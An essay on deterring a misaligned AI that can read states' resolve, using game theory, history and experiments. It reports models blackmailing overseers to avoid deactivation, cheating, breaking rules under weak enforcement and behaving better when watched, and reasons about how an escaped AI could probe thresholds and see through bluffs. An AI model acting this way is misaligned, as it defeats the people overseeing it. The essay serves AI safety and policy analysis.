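# Can states make credible threats against an AI that predicts their resolve?

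## Threats, resolve and the kind of AI in question

Deterrence means keeping someone from acting by threatening to punish them if they do. States have long practised it, and the nuclear powers have built much of their defence policy on it since 1945. In principle, it applies to any opponent with something to lose. There is a small, recent literature on whether it would apply to an artificial intelligence, such as a military system that had escaped human control and was pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Such a system might be very good at judging whether a threat was serious, and many threats between states depend on the other side being unsure.

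Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sets out the economist Thomas Schelling's classic conditions for a deterrent threat. The target has to understand what it must not do. The threatened punishment has to harm something the target values, and the target has to believe that the state will carry it out. The threat also has to carry an assurance that the state will not punish a target that complies, because a target that expects punishment either way has no reason to hold back. Lonergan stresses that all of this depends on the target's perception, so a government that is determined to strike back can still fail to deter if the target doesn't believe it.

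Something like this happened in 1914. On 29 July, when Austria-Hungary was already at war with Serbia, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, warned the German ambassador that Britain might not stand aside if the war spread to France. The warning was vague, partly because Grey's cabinet was split and had not decided what to do. The German chancellor wavered and for a night pressed Austria-Hungary to accept mediation. But the German war plan called for an attack through Belgium. German troops crossed the Belgian border on 4 August, and Britain declared war that night.

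The act that a state warns against is its red line, and the punishment it threatens is the response. In 1914, Britain's resolve was the losses its government would accept to carry out its threat, and the threat's credibility was how likely Berlin thought Britain was to do so. Credibility can be too low for the state's actual resolve, as it was then, when Britain meant its threat and Berlin discounted it. It can also be too high. A bluff is a threat that the state would not carry out, and it deters as well as a real threat for as long as the target believes it.

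Resolve is private information, meaning that a government knows its own resolve but its rival cannot see it. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) argues that rational states could end up in a war both would have preferred to avoid through only two mechanisms. One is that each government has private information about its strength and resolve and a motive to misrepresent it. An irresolute government gains by sounding firm, so firm words are weak evidence of resolve. This explains the interest in costly signals, which are acts, such as mobilising an army, that a less resolved government would be unwilling to take.

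Another reason to doubt threats is that once the victim has resisted, the threat has already failed, and carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture first given in 1959, shows this with a small game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts the result or punishes. Ellsberg listed four ways round the problem: the threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear (or be) irrational. Slantchev's lecture notes, *credible commitments*, add that a threat is a burden to its maker only when it fails, whereas a promise is a burden when it succeeds. Governments are therefore tempted to bluff, since they don't have to do anything further if the bluff works.

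### When a threat is enough

The target's side of the matter comes down to one inequality. It holds back when

p × L > G

where p is the probability it assigns to the response, L is the loss the response would bring, and G is what it would gain by crossing the line.

Suppose an AI gains 20 by crossing a red line and loses 100 if the response comes. The units are arbitrary. The AI keeps its gain in either case, so crossing is worth 20 − 100p to it on average. If it puts the chance of a response at 0.1, crossing is worth 10 and it crosses. At 0.5 crossing is worth −30 and it holds back. The break-even point is 0.2. (If the response also stripped the AI of whatever it had taken, the break-even point would drop to one in six.)

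So a one-in-four chance of a response would be enough, and the state does not need to make it certain or even likely. The state could also threaten a heavier response, since doubling the loss to 200 lowers the break-even point to 0.1. But heavier responses are usually worse for the state too, which makes it less likely to carry them out, and p may fall faster than L rises.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) makes a similar comparison in a model of an artificial general intelligence facing human authorities. If confrontation is worth less to the AI than peace, it prefers to cooperate with humans who trust it. But there is a second equilibrium in which each side attacks because it expects the other to, and a credible threat does not by itself rule that out.

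### The AI in question

The problem arises with an AI that has goals of its own and pursues them by weighing gains against losses. It is powerful enough to seize something of value, but a determined state could still hurt it, for instance by destroying the data centres it runs on. States don't need to deter a helpless AI, because its operators can switch it off. Threats would not deter an all-powerful AI, because no government could harm it.

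Three abilities set the AI apart from a human adversary. It can read the resolve of particular leaders, predicting better than they can whether they would go through with a response. It can see through institutions, using the divisions among a government's ministries, commanders, legislators and allies to work out what the whole will do, however firm the official line. And it can probe thresholds, taking small, reversible steps to find out where the response begins.

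These abilities are assumptions. Nobody has shown an AI that has them at anything like this strength, and how well current systems predict people has to be measured. The abilities also would not always work against the state. A perfect forecaster in Berlin would have known on 29 July 1914 that Britain would fight, days before the British cabinet did, and might have advised against the march through Belgium. Lonergan makes a related argument that when states use AI to forecast one another, more reliable predictions ought to help deterrence, because it tends to fail through uncertainty and misperception.

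### Whether deterrence applies to an AI at all

In the Los Alamos National Laboratory paper *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. They think a highly capable AI outside human control is unlikely to share those incentives. They expect economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force to lose their effect once such an AI can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power and energy.

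This conflates a claim about motive with a claim about power. The claim about motive is weaker, and it is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the AI as "self-preserving", because a system that acts to preserve itself has something to lose.

Thompson (2025) gives the fuller reply in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, using a game. A misaligned superintelligence, one that gives no weight to human welfare, needs zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. The AI moves first and either buys or steals. If it steals, the humans can accept the loss or pay to impose a sanction, such as a cap on the AI's electricity and computing power. The AI does best by stealing without being sanctioned, less well by buying, and worst by stealing and being sanctioned. Thompson solves the game backwards from the humans' choice. If the sanction would cost the humans less than the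 theft, they will impose it, so the AI, foreseeing this, buys. If the sanction would cost them more, they will accept the loss, so the AI steals.

The answer does not depend on whether the AI cares about people. Thompson argues that, whatever its final goal, the AI will get further by taking the route that uses up the least of its resources, and that a credible sanction makes trade that route. One can object that Thompson's model assumes the AI compares routes this way instead of deriving it, but *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches an inequality of the same form from a model of selection. In that model, monitors have some probability of detecting misaligned variants in a population of AIs, and they remove a fraction of the resources of those they detect. The misaligned variants spread only if that probability times that fraction is smaller than the advantage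 they get from keeping what an aligned variant would hand over to humans.

Thompson largely concedes the point about power. Sanctions are never worth imposing on an AI that can evade or undo any punishment, so Thompson has to look for other restraints: rival AIs to which humans could flee, a patient AI's interest in keeping its human subjects productive, or people's ability to withhold goods they have not yet made. The threat of retaliation does not restrain the AI in any of these cases. The Los Alamos objection therefore holds for an AI beyond all punishment, but it is much less persuasive for one that a state can still hurt. Thompson's AI also knows exactly what a sanction or a theft would cost the humans, so they cannot bluff.

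Experiments on existing systems give more mixed results. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A state regulation required environmentally certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when the prompt stated only the rule. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, equal to the saving, its compliance fell to 34%. Under strong enforcement it returned to 100%. This roughly fits the inequality above, except that a weak threat produced less compliance than no threat. Other models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, complied at least 90% of the time whatever the fine, provided the rule was worded as a command.

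*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* (2026) used a scenario in which a model faces deactivation and can blackmail the person deciding whether to deactivate it. As the stated probability of an audit rose, harmful behaviour in three models fell by 18 to 49 percentage points. Some of this drop may only reflect better behaviour under observation, since one of the three, Anthropic's Sonnet 4, improved about as much when the prompt called the scenario a test. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a warning of oversight cut cheating by the Chinese model Kimi K3 from 95% to 43%. The warning had no effect on models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose earlier refusals to cheat had most often cited deterrence. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, found that sanctions in a simulated town did not change the punished agent's behaviour, though most of the crime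 came from a single agent whose prompt instigated it.

Sensitivity to threats therefore varies between systems, and knowing that a system is an AI is not enough to infer it. These experiments also differ greatly from a confrontation with a state; the purchasing assistants, for example, were buying toner cartridges. It is still an assumption, too, that the AI weighs costs, though this has better support than the assumption that it has the three abilities.

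### What a response would cost the state

Thompson's condition for a credible sanction depends on whether the response would harm the threatening side more than the offence would. Against an AI that had spread around the world, it often might. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three ways the United States could conceivably try to disable such an AI, alone and at short notice. Vermeer does not consider deterrence, but a government that wanted to threaten such an AI with serious loss would probably have to threaten something of this kind.

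One option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Ordinary building materials might protect much of the equipment inside data centres, while the electricity grid that people depend on could suffer catastrophic damage. Unless they were told beforehand, other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like a first strike and might retaliate.

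Another option is to shut down the internet. The US government has some leverage, since nine of the twelve organisations that run the root servers of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, are based in the United States. But a capable AI might use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical network would mean dealing with more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. A shutdown would also cut connections that finance, traffic control, public safety and the armed forces rely on, and would at best contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove it, and organise that work offline.

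Vermeer's remaining option is to release narrower AI programs that compete with the rogue system for computing power, or find and delete it. This would be more precise if it worked, but the programs are speculative and might escape control themselves.

A government might accept any of this to stop an AI that was about to destroy the country, which is the only sort of case Vermeer considers. It is hard to imagine one accepting it because an AI had quietly taken over a few servers. Milder responses, such as cutting the power to one cluster of data centres, are more credible because they do less damage to the state, but they also harm the AI less, particularly if it has copies elsewhere. Suppose the AI with 20 to gain puts the chance of a pulse attack at 0.05. Even if it would lose the full 100 in the attack, its expected loss is only 5. If it instead regards a local power cut as certain but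 would lose only 10, its expected loss is 10. Both losses are smaller than the gain of 20, so the AI crosses the line in either case.

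## How well AI predicts people, and leaders in a crisis

Whether a threat deters depends on p, the probability the target assigns to the threat being carried out. An AI that could read resolve would estimate p well. Researchers have measured how well current models predict survey answers, laboratory choices and the results of experiments, and the models are much better at some of these than at others. There is far less evidence about how well they predict heads of government. The CIA and the Pentagon's research agency have taken an interest in predicting leaders, and the most detailed simulation of a nuclear crisis had AI models playing both sides.

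### Predicting people better than they predict themselves

Researchers can test this claim directly by asking people what they will do, having the AI predict the same behavior, and counting which predictions came true more often.

An AI doesn't need to be very accurate to predict people better than they predict themselves, at least when a choice demands something of them and would reflect well on them. In an experiment that the psychologist Steven Sherman published in 1980, callers asked people whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society if asked. About 48% said yes, but when callers made the real request to a comparable group, only 4% agreed. A machine with no information about the second group could have predicted that everyone would refuse and been right about 96% of them, while forecasts like the first group's would have been wrong about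 at least 44%. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning reported a slightly smaller gap in 2000. In their study, 83% of Cornell University students expected to buy a flower in a coming charity sale, and 43% did. The students expected only 56% of their fellow students to buy one, so they predicted others better than they predicted themselves.

A leader who sincerely expects to retaliate could be wrong in the same way, and an outsider who knows what such leaders usually do could predict the decision correctly. In Sherman's experiment, however, saying that they would help made people much more likely to do it. When callers later made the real request to the people who had predicted their own answer, 31% agreed. If officials are at all like this, a government that has publicly predicted that it would retaliate is more likely to do so than one would expect from its record.

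Most studies of AI prediction ask people the same questions twice, often a couple of weeks apart, and compare the machine's accuracy with how often the two sets of answers agree. They do not collect self-forecasts, so their benchmark measures how stable people's answers are, not how well people know themselves. A machine could also beat this benchmark without any deep insight into people. If someone answers yes on 80% of occasions, at random, two of their answers will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a machine that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time.

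It also helps to compare a model's accuracy with the score it would get by predicting the most common answer for everyone. Some high accuracy figures look much less impressive after that comparison.

### Averages and single choices

Models have done well at predicting averages. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), a study in *Nature* led by the Harvard psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with 469 measured effects and 119,330 American participants. GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample of Americans would respond under each condition of an experiment, and the team used the difference between conditions as the forecast of the effect. The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using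 Large Language Models*, used a slightly different sample and reported a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect.

GPT-4 predicted experimental results about as accurately as the pooled forecasts of people. It stayed accurate on experiments that were unpublished when its training data ended, so it was not just remembering results. It ranked effects well but estimated their sizes poorly. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that its estimates were around twice the real effects, and that combining its forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone. In a second set of 15 very large studies, its forecasts correlated less strongly with the results, though still at a level comparable to pooled expert forecasts.

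An AI with this skill could probably forecast how a public would react to a threat or to a first report of casualties. Public reaction matters in a democracy, but forecasting it is a different task from forecasting what one president will decide.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) predicted people's single choices in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They took Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on the records of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. They held back a tenth of the participants for testing. The resulting model, Centaur, assigns a probability to each thing a participant might do next. Its score is the average of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to what the participant actually did, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, which means it typically gave the actual choice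 a probability of about 64%. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58 (about 56%), and psychologists' specialised models scored 0.56 (about 57%).

Centaur also beat Llama on experiments unlike those in its training data. One changed the story around a familiar task, another added a third option to a choice between two, and a third tested logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept out of the training set. In a test on economic games, Centaur predicted people's choices with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%, so it had learned something specific to people.

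Centaur is given a participant's earlier choices in the same experiment before it predicts the next one, and its data contain about 178 choices per person on average. A military AI would lack this advantage, because there is no comparable record of a president deciding whether to retaliate. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, also tried using Centaur to simulate particular individuals and found its performance unsatisfactory, perhaps because of the underlying Llama model or the way they formatted their questions.

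### Simulating one person

A few researchers have simulated particular people and checked the simulations against the real people, which is closer to what predicting a person's resolve would require. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and their views on society, for about two hours each. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-established questionnaire on American attitudes, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated all three. The researchers gave a language model what each participant had said and asked it to answer as that person would.

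In the study's 2024 version, the simulations predicted participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers. The revised version uses a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and adds simulations based on both the interview and the participant's survey answers, excluding answers to the questions being predicted. Its main results are below. Errors in the games are on a scale from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

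| Predictor | Survey answers right | Average error in games |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| Most common answer, or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Simulation from interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Measured the same way as the 85% figure, the best of these simulations now reaches 92% of people's own consistency. Predicting the most common answer for everyone would reach 75%, so the simulation closes about two thirds of the remaining gap. Knowing about the person therefore still improves the predictions, and it does not require much material. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of the interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Leaders leave far more material than a two-hour interview, so an AI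 could probably predict many of their stated opinions.

In the games, however, more information about the person did not improve predictions at all. These games included dividing a sum of money with someone else and deciding how far to trust a partner with it. No simulation did better than predicting the average choice for everybody. The participants' choices on the two occasions correlated at 0.90, so the simulations missed stable differences between people.

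This is directly relevant to resolve, which is about what someone will do even when it harms them. What the participants said about themselves helped the model predict what else they would say, but not what they would do with money at stake. A few dollars are a poor stand-in for a war, and a model trained on governments' actual decisions might do better than one working from interviews, though it would have few decisions to train on.

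Park and colleagues trace the failure to what they call hyper-rationality. The simulated players came closer than real people to the choices that earn the most money. Economists at HSE University in Moscow found the same tendency in a guessing game where the player whose number is closest to a set fraction of the average wins. The best number depends on how far ahead the other players think, and language models picked numbers suited to opponents more sophisticated than people usually are.

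An AI that overrated human rationality would expect too little retaliation and would mistake some real threats for bluffs, because carrying out a threat that has failed usually leaves the threatener worse off, as Ellsberg's blackmail game shows. Training on human data may not fix this. When Park and colleagues trained an open model on other participants' answers, it erred in the opposite direction, predicting that people would be more generous than they were. It also predicted the same answer for nearly everyone in the games.

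### Telling one person from another

Peng and colleagues distinguish between getting close to the right answer and telling people apart. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to build "digital twins" of Americans who had each answered some 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background. They then ran 19 studies on both the people and the twins, on subjects from political attitudes to job applications, and compared 164 outcomes. Some of the studies were new or unpublished, so their results could not have been in the model's training data.

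The twins were 75% accurate, meaning their answers missed by a quarter of the scale on average. Random answers would have been 63% accurate, and simulations that knew only a person's demographics did about as well as the twins. Peng and colleagues also tested whether people who scored high on a question had twins who scored high on it. The average correlation was about 0.2, so the twins' answers accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people.

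A simulation can have high accuracy but low correlation. On one question about feeling a lack of control, adding the full personal data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Most answers were close together, so a simulation could come near everyone's answer without capturing how people differed.

To judge a threat, the AI needs to tell people apart. Knowing how the average head of government would respond gives it a starting estimate, but the government making the threat wants to seem firmer than average, and the AI has to decide whether it is. The twins were worse at politics than at most other subjects. They were also more accurate for people with moderate political views, so they may be less accurate for a leader who came to power by having strong ones. GPT-4.1 is an old model by now, and a current one would probably do better on many of these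 questions, but the economic games are a reason not to assume it would improve on all of them.

### Simulated presidents

Intelligence agencies have long tried to predict foreign leaders, and some now use language models to do it. According to *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times report carried by The Star, the CIA spent two years developing a chatbot that lets its analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. It helps with a job that teams of analysts already did, building profiles of leaders from secret and public sources. A chatbot can talk like a leader and still predict the leader's actions poorly, and the report gives no figures for how often the virtual leaders are right. Such figures would be hard to produce, because an agency would have to record forecasts and then wait for the real leader to face the same choice.

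The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds speculative research for the Pentagon, opened a programme called Kallisti in February 2025. DARPA (2025) asked for "an algorithmic theory of mind" that would model what an adversary believes about its situation, how it weighs risks and rewards, and what strategies it will use. Human experts would work with the algorithms to test courses of action in simulation. The purpose is deterrence and compellence, which means pressing an adversary to do something. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted* (2025), officials want to use the results to choose better ways to deter adversaries or give them incentives.

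Kallisti's notice shows that a government regards reading an opponent's resolve as a practical research problem. The notice states a goal and is not evidence that anyone can do this. If the methods worked, an AI outside human control could presumably use them against the government that funded them.

### Payne's nuclear crises

The fullest record of AI models forecasting an opponent in a crisis comes from a simulation by Kenneth Payne of King's College London (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources, a feared first strike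 and a threat to the regime's survival. Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines between 12 and 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then forecast the opponent's next action. It then chose a signal, which was a statement of what it would do, and an action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, so each saw the other's signal and action only afterwards. The models could look back over the opponent's last five turns and compare its signals with its actions.

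The models chose from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number but showed the models only the descriptions. Nuclear signalling counted as 125, a nuclear demonstration as 250, an explicit nuclear threat as 350, the first use of tactical nuclear weapons as 450, a threat to destroy cities as 850 and all-out nuclear war as 1,000. An action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally coming out one to three steps higher than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

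Payne compared the forecasts with what the opponents then did. A positive bias means that opponents were more aggressive than the model expected.

| Forecaster | Average error (points) | Bias | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

An error of 85 points is slightly less than the distance between a nuclear demonstration and an explicit nuclear threat. This may be less impressive than it sounds, because moves in a crisis often resemble the ones before them. It would help to know how large the error would be if one simply predicted that the opponent would repeat its last move. The last column matters more for deterrence, because it shows how often a model badly underestimated the opponent's next move. Those cases made up between one in seventeen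 and one in nine of the forecasts.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained. It made many threats but did little, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. The other models noticed this pattern, and Claude Sonnet 4 called it a systematic bluffer, which was a fair description at the time. With a deadline approaching, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive and won six out of eight games.

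In one of these, Claude Sonnet 4 was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had failed to carry out an earlier threat, which Claude took as a sign that its resolve was cracking, and Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened strategic nuclear strikes instead and won. In another game, Gemini 3 Flash cited GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out and forecast an all-out conventional effort. GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. In a third, Gemini 3 Flash remarked that its opponent's "crying wolf" might conceal a real strike, but still forecast only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, one step below all-out nuclear war. In both of Gemini's games, an accident then turned GPT-5.2's choice into all-out nuclear war, but the forecasts were already far too low.

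The forecasters had read GPT-5.2's record correctly, but that record came from turns on which it could safely wait, and it behaved differently once waiting meant certain defeat. An AI could make a similar mistake about a state that has overlooked many small provocations. After studying the state's conduct for years, it could reasonably conclude that the state never retaliates, and then cross the one line the state would fight over. The threat would then have failed to deter the AI, even if the state won the fight.

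The models were also worse than one might expect at learning to read each other's signals. At low levels of escalation, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it said 84% of the time. At higher levels, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70% of its moves. Its opponents had evidence of this but mostly failed to adjust. They also mistook accidents for deliberate aggression, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended.

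### What the threats achieved

The models made 285 explicit conditional threats, and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27%. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to carry them out. Claude Sonnet 4 made 34 and followed through more reliably, but its threats worked 29% of the time, hardly more than the overall rate. Opponents backed down after 25% of actions at the nuclear level. After the actual use of tactical nuclear weapons, they backed down 18% of the time on one of Payne's counts and 14% on another. The ladder had eight options for making some concession, but no model chose any of them in any game.

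The 285 threats in Payne's study rarely made an opponent de-escalate, but they do not quite establish Payne's conclusion that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. If one side threatens to strike if the other advances further, and the other stays where it is, the threat has worked, but Payne's method counts it as a failure because nobody de-escalated. It would also help to know how often the models de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

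Credibility did not reliably prevent escalation either. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 found each other highly credible, yet their game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible and played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These are single games, but the difference makes sense because a copy of GPT-5.2 could trust its opponent to show restraint.

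In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got quite different results. They set AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them choose their own objectives. The players avoided war, even when one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when that side was given an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms. In Payne's simulation, by contrast, 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use. League and Dawson point out that their players could also propose any move instead of choosing from a list, and that a few runs of each version are too few to show which difference mattered. If the objective mattered, their result is little comfort here, because an AI that needs deterring is assumed to have an objective.

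Payne's results are also dated. The developers have since replaced all three models, and Claude Sonnet 4 was already nine months old when the study came out. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Most importantly here, the models were predicting other models. A person facing defeat may be more or less predictable than GPT-5.2 was.

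AI has been tested against people, but none of the tests quite measures how well it predicts leaders in a crisis. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with explicit predictions of what the other players would do, entered an online league for Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal. Over 40 games it finished in the top tenth of those who had played more than once. Diplomacy rewards reading other people's intentions, but players risk only losing a game. Payne also cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues between language models and national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and could not capture meaningful differences between opponents. However, the comparison did not test how well the models could forecast the experts' choices. A better test would record current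 models' forecasts of what experienced officials will decide, then have the officials make those decisions under pressure.

### The limits on any predictor

One obstacle that better models will not remove is the shortage of past cases. Political scientists count around 500 international crises since the end of the First World War, most of them nothing like a confrontation with an AI, and no government has ever had to decide whether to answer a nuclear attack with one of its own. Few leaders face more than two or three serious crises in office. With so few cases, it is hard to train a predictor or measure its accuracy. If an AI had predicted nine out of ten crises correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy would run from about 56% to more than 99%. With such a record, an AI deciding whether to risk destruction would be uncertain about its own reliability as well as the state's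 resolve.

An AI could practise predicting leaders on their many smaller decisions, such as sanctions, expulsions of diplomats and limited air strikes. GPT-5.2's opponents also had many smaller decisions to judge it by.

Secrecy and deception are another obstacle. The participants in Park and colleagues' study were paid $60 to talk about their lives and had little reason to mislead anyone, whereas governments have strong reasons to, as Fearon's argument about private information implies. An AI might learn some of what they hide by stealing documents or listening in on meetings, but some of what matters is never in a document it could steal. Each new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay sealed aboard the submarines, and officials destroy them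 unread when the prime minister leaves office. Past prime ministers' instructions, which would be useful for training a predictor, therefore no longer exist.

A government's resolve is hardest to predict when the government has not made up its mind, because there is no hidden decision to discover. The standard example is the United States and Korea in 1950. The American military chiefs had decided in 1947 that South Korea was of little strategic value, and the last American combat troops left in June 1949. In January 1950 the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a Pacific defence line that ran through Japan and the Philippines and excluded South Korea. That spring Stalin approved a North Korean plan to invade, having apparently concluded that the Americans were unlikely to fight.

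North Korea attacked on 25 June. Two days later President Truman announced that American air and naval forces would support the South, and on 30 June he committed ground troops. More than 36,000 Americans died in the war that followed.

In May 1950, the US government had no plan to fight for South Korea, not even a secret one. An AI with access to every file and private conversation in Washington could have reported this accurately, but it would have been mistaken if it had then predicted that the United States wouldn't fight. Truman decided to fight in response to North Korea's invasion, which looked to him like the aggression of the 1930s and the failure to stop it.

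A better predictor would instead have asked how these particular people would react on the morning after an invasion. There was evidence about that too. Truman often drew lessons from the 1930s, the opposition was already attacking his administration for having "lost" China to the communists, and the United Nations had sponsored elections in the South. So resolve can sometimes be predicted before it exists, and an AI that understood Truman well enough might have predicted his reaction better than he could have himself in May. But it would have had to decide how much weight to give Truman's view of history against the settled advice of his generals, with hardly any comparable cases to learn from.

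In May 1950, a careful reader of all this evidence might have put the chance of American intervention at 10% or at 40%, with no good way to show which was right. An AI with 20 to gain and 100 to lose breaks even when the chance of intervention is one in five, so it would attack on the lower estimate but not on the higher one.

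## Bluffing against an AI that can read resolve

A bluff works because its target cannot tell it from a threat that the government means. Suppose a hundred governments have each drawn a red line against the AI that gains 20 by crossing one and loses 100 if the government responds. Thirty of them would respond and seventy are bluffing. If the AI knows these proportions but not which government is which, its expected loss from crossing any one line is 0.3 × 100 = 30, which is more than the 20 it gains. It therefore crosses none of the lines, including those drawn by the seventy bluffers.

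The bluffing governments are safe because the other thirty would respond. If only ten would, the average loss would fall to 10 and the AI would cross every line, including the ten that governments were ready to defend.

Slantchev's *Military Threats* gives the Rhineland as an example of a successful bluff. Treaties required Germany to keep troops out of this German region beside France, but Hitler sent them in in 1936. French leaders thought Germany would probably fight to stay, and they were not prepared for such a war. According to Slantchev, Hitler would not have fought, but the French did not know this. In 1939 Britain and France meant their promise to fight for Poland, but Hitler still invaded.

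The target also learns something from the threat itself, because some governments wouldn't make one. In one of Slantchev's examples, a government values a disputed good at anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. It makes a threat if it values the good above 1/2, and it would fight if it values the good above 3/4. The chance that it would fight is 25% before any threat and 50% once it has made one. The 30% in the example above is therefore the share that would fight among governments that have made a threat, which is likely to be higher than the share among all governments.

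### When the AI can read each government

Now give the AI a reading of each government that is right with probability a, whether the government is resolved or bluffing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a government will respond even though the AI reads it as a bluffer is

0.3(1 − a) / [0.3(1 − a) + 0.7a]

The numerator is the share of governments that are resolved but misread as bluffers. The denominator adds the bluffers the AI recognises, so it covers every government the AI takes for a bluffer. The AI crosses when the fraction is below its break-even point of 0.2, which happens when a exceeds 12/19, or about 63%.

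An AI that is right 60% of the time misreads 12 of the 30 resolved governments and recognises 42 of the 70 bluffers. Of the 54 governments it takes for bluffers, 22% would respond, so it still holds back from everyone. At 80% accuracy it misreads 6 resolved governments and recognises 56 bluffers. Fewer than 10% of those 62 would respond, so it crosses all 62 lines. The 63% accuracy it needs before it starts crossing lines is modest, since guessing at random would be right half the time, but nobody has measured whether current systems reach it for heads of government.

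Severe threats can work even against an AI that predicts resolve moderately well. If the response would make the AI lose 1,000 instead of 100, its break-even point falls to 0.02 and it needs an accuracy of 21/22, or about 95%. An AI that is right 90% of the time would recognise 63 bluffers but misread 3 resolved governments as bluffing. Of the 66 governments it took for bluffers, 4.5% would therefore respond, so defying one would carry an expected loss of 45, more than twice what the AI stands to gain. All seventy bluffs would still work.

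Threats remain credible against an AI that can read resolve only if governments are still willing to carry them out, which is less likely when the threatened response is heavier. The table shows how accurate the AI's predictions must be before it starts to defy governments it predicts are bluffing.

| Share that would respond | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 95% |
| 10% | Crosses without any reading | 84% |
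| 3% | Crosses without any reading | 60% |

If making the punishment ten times worse cuts the chance that governments will inflict it from 30% to 3%, the AI can recognize the heavier threat as a bluff slightly more easily than the lighter one.

The AI also has to know how accurate it is. Suppose it starts by treating every accuracy between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After n correct readings and no mistakes, its estimate of its accuracy should be (n + 1)/(n + 2). One correct reading raises the estimate to 67%, which is enough for it to defy the lighter threat. To defy the heavier one, it would need 21 correct readings in a row, and serious crises are too rare for it to build up that record quickly.

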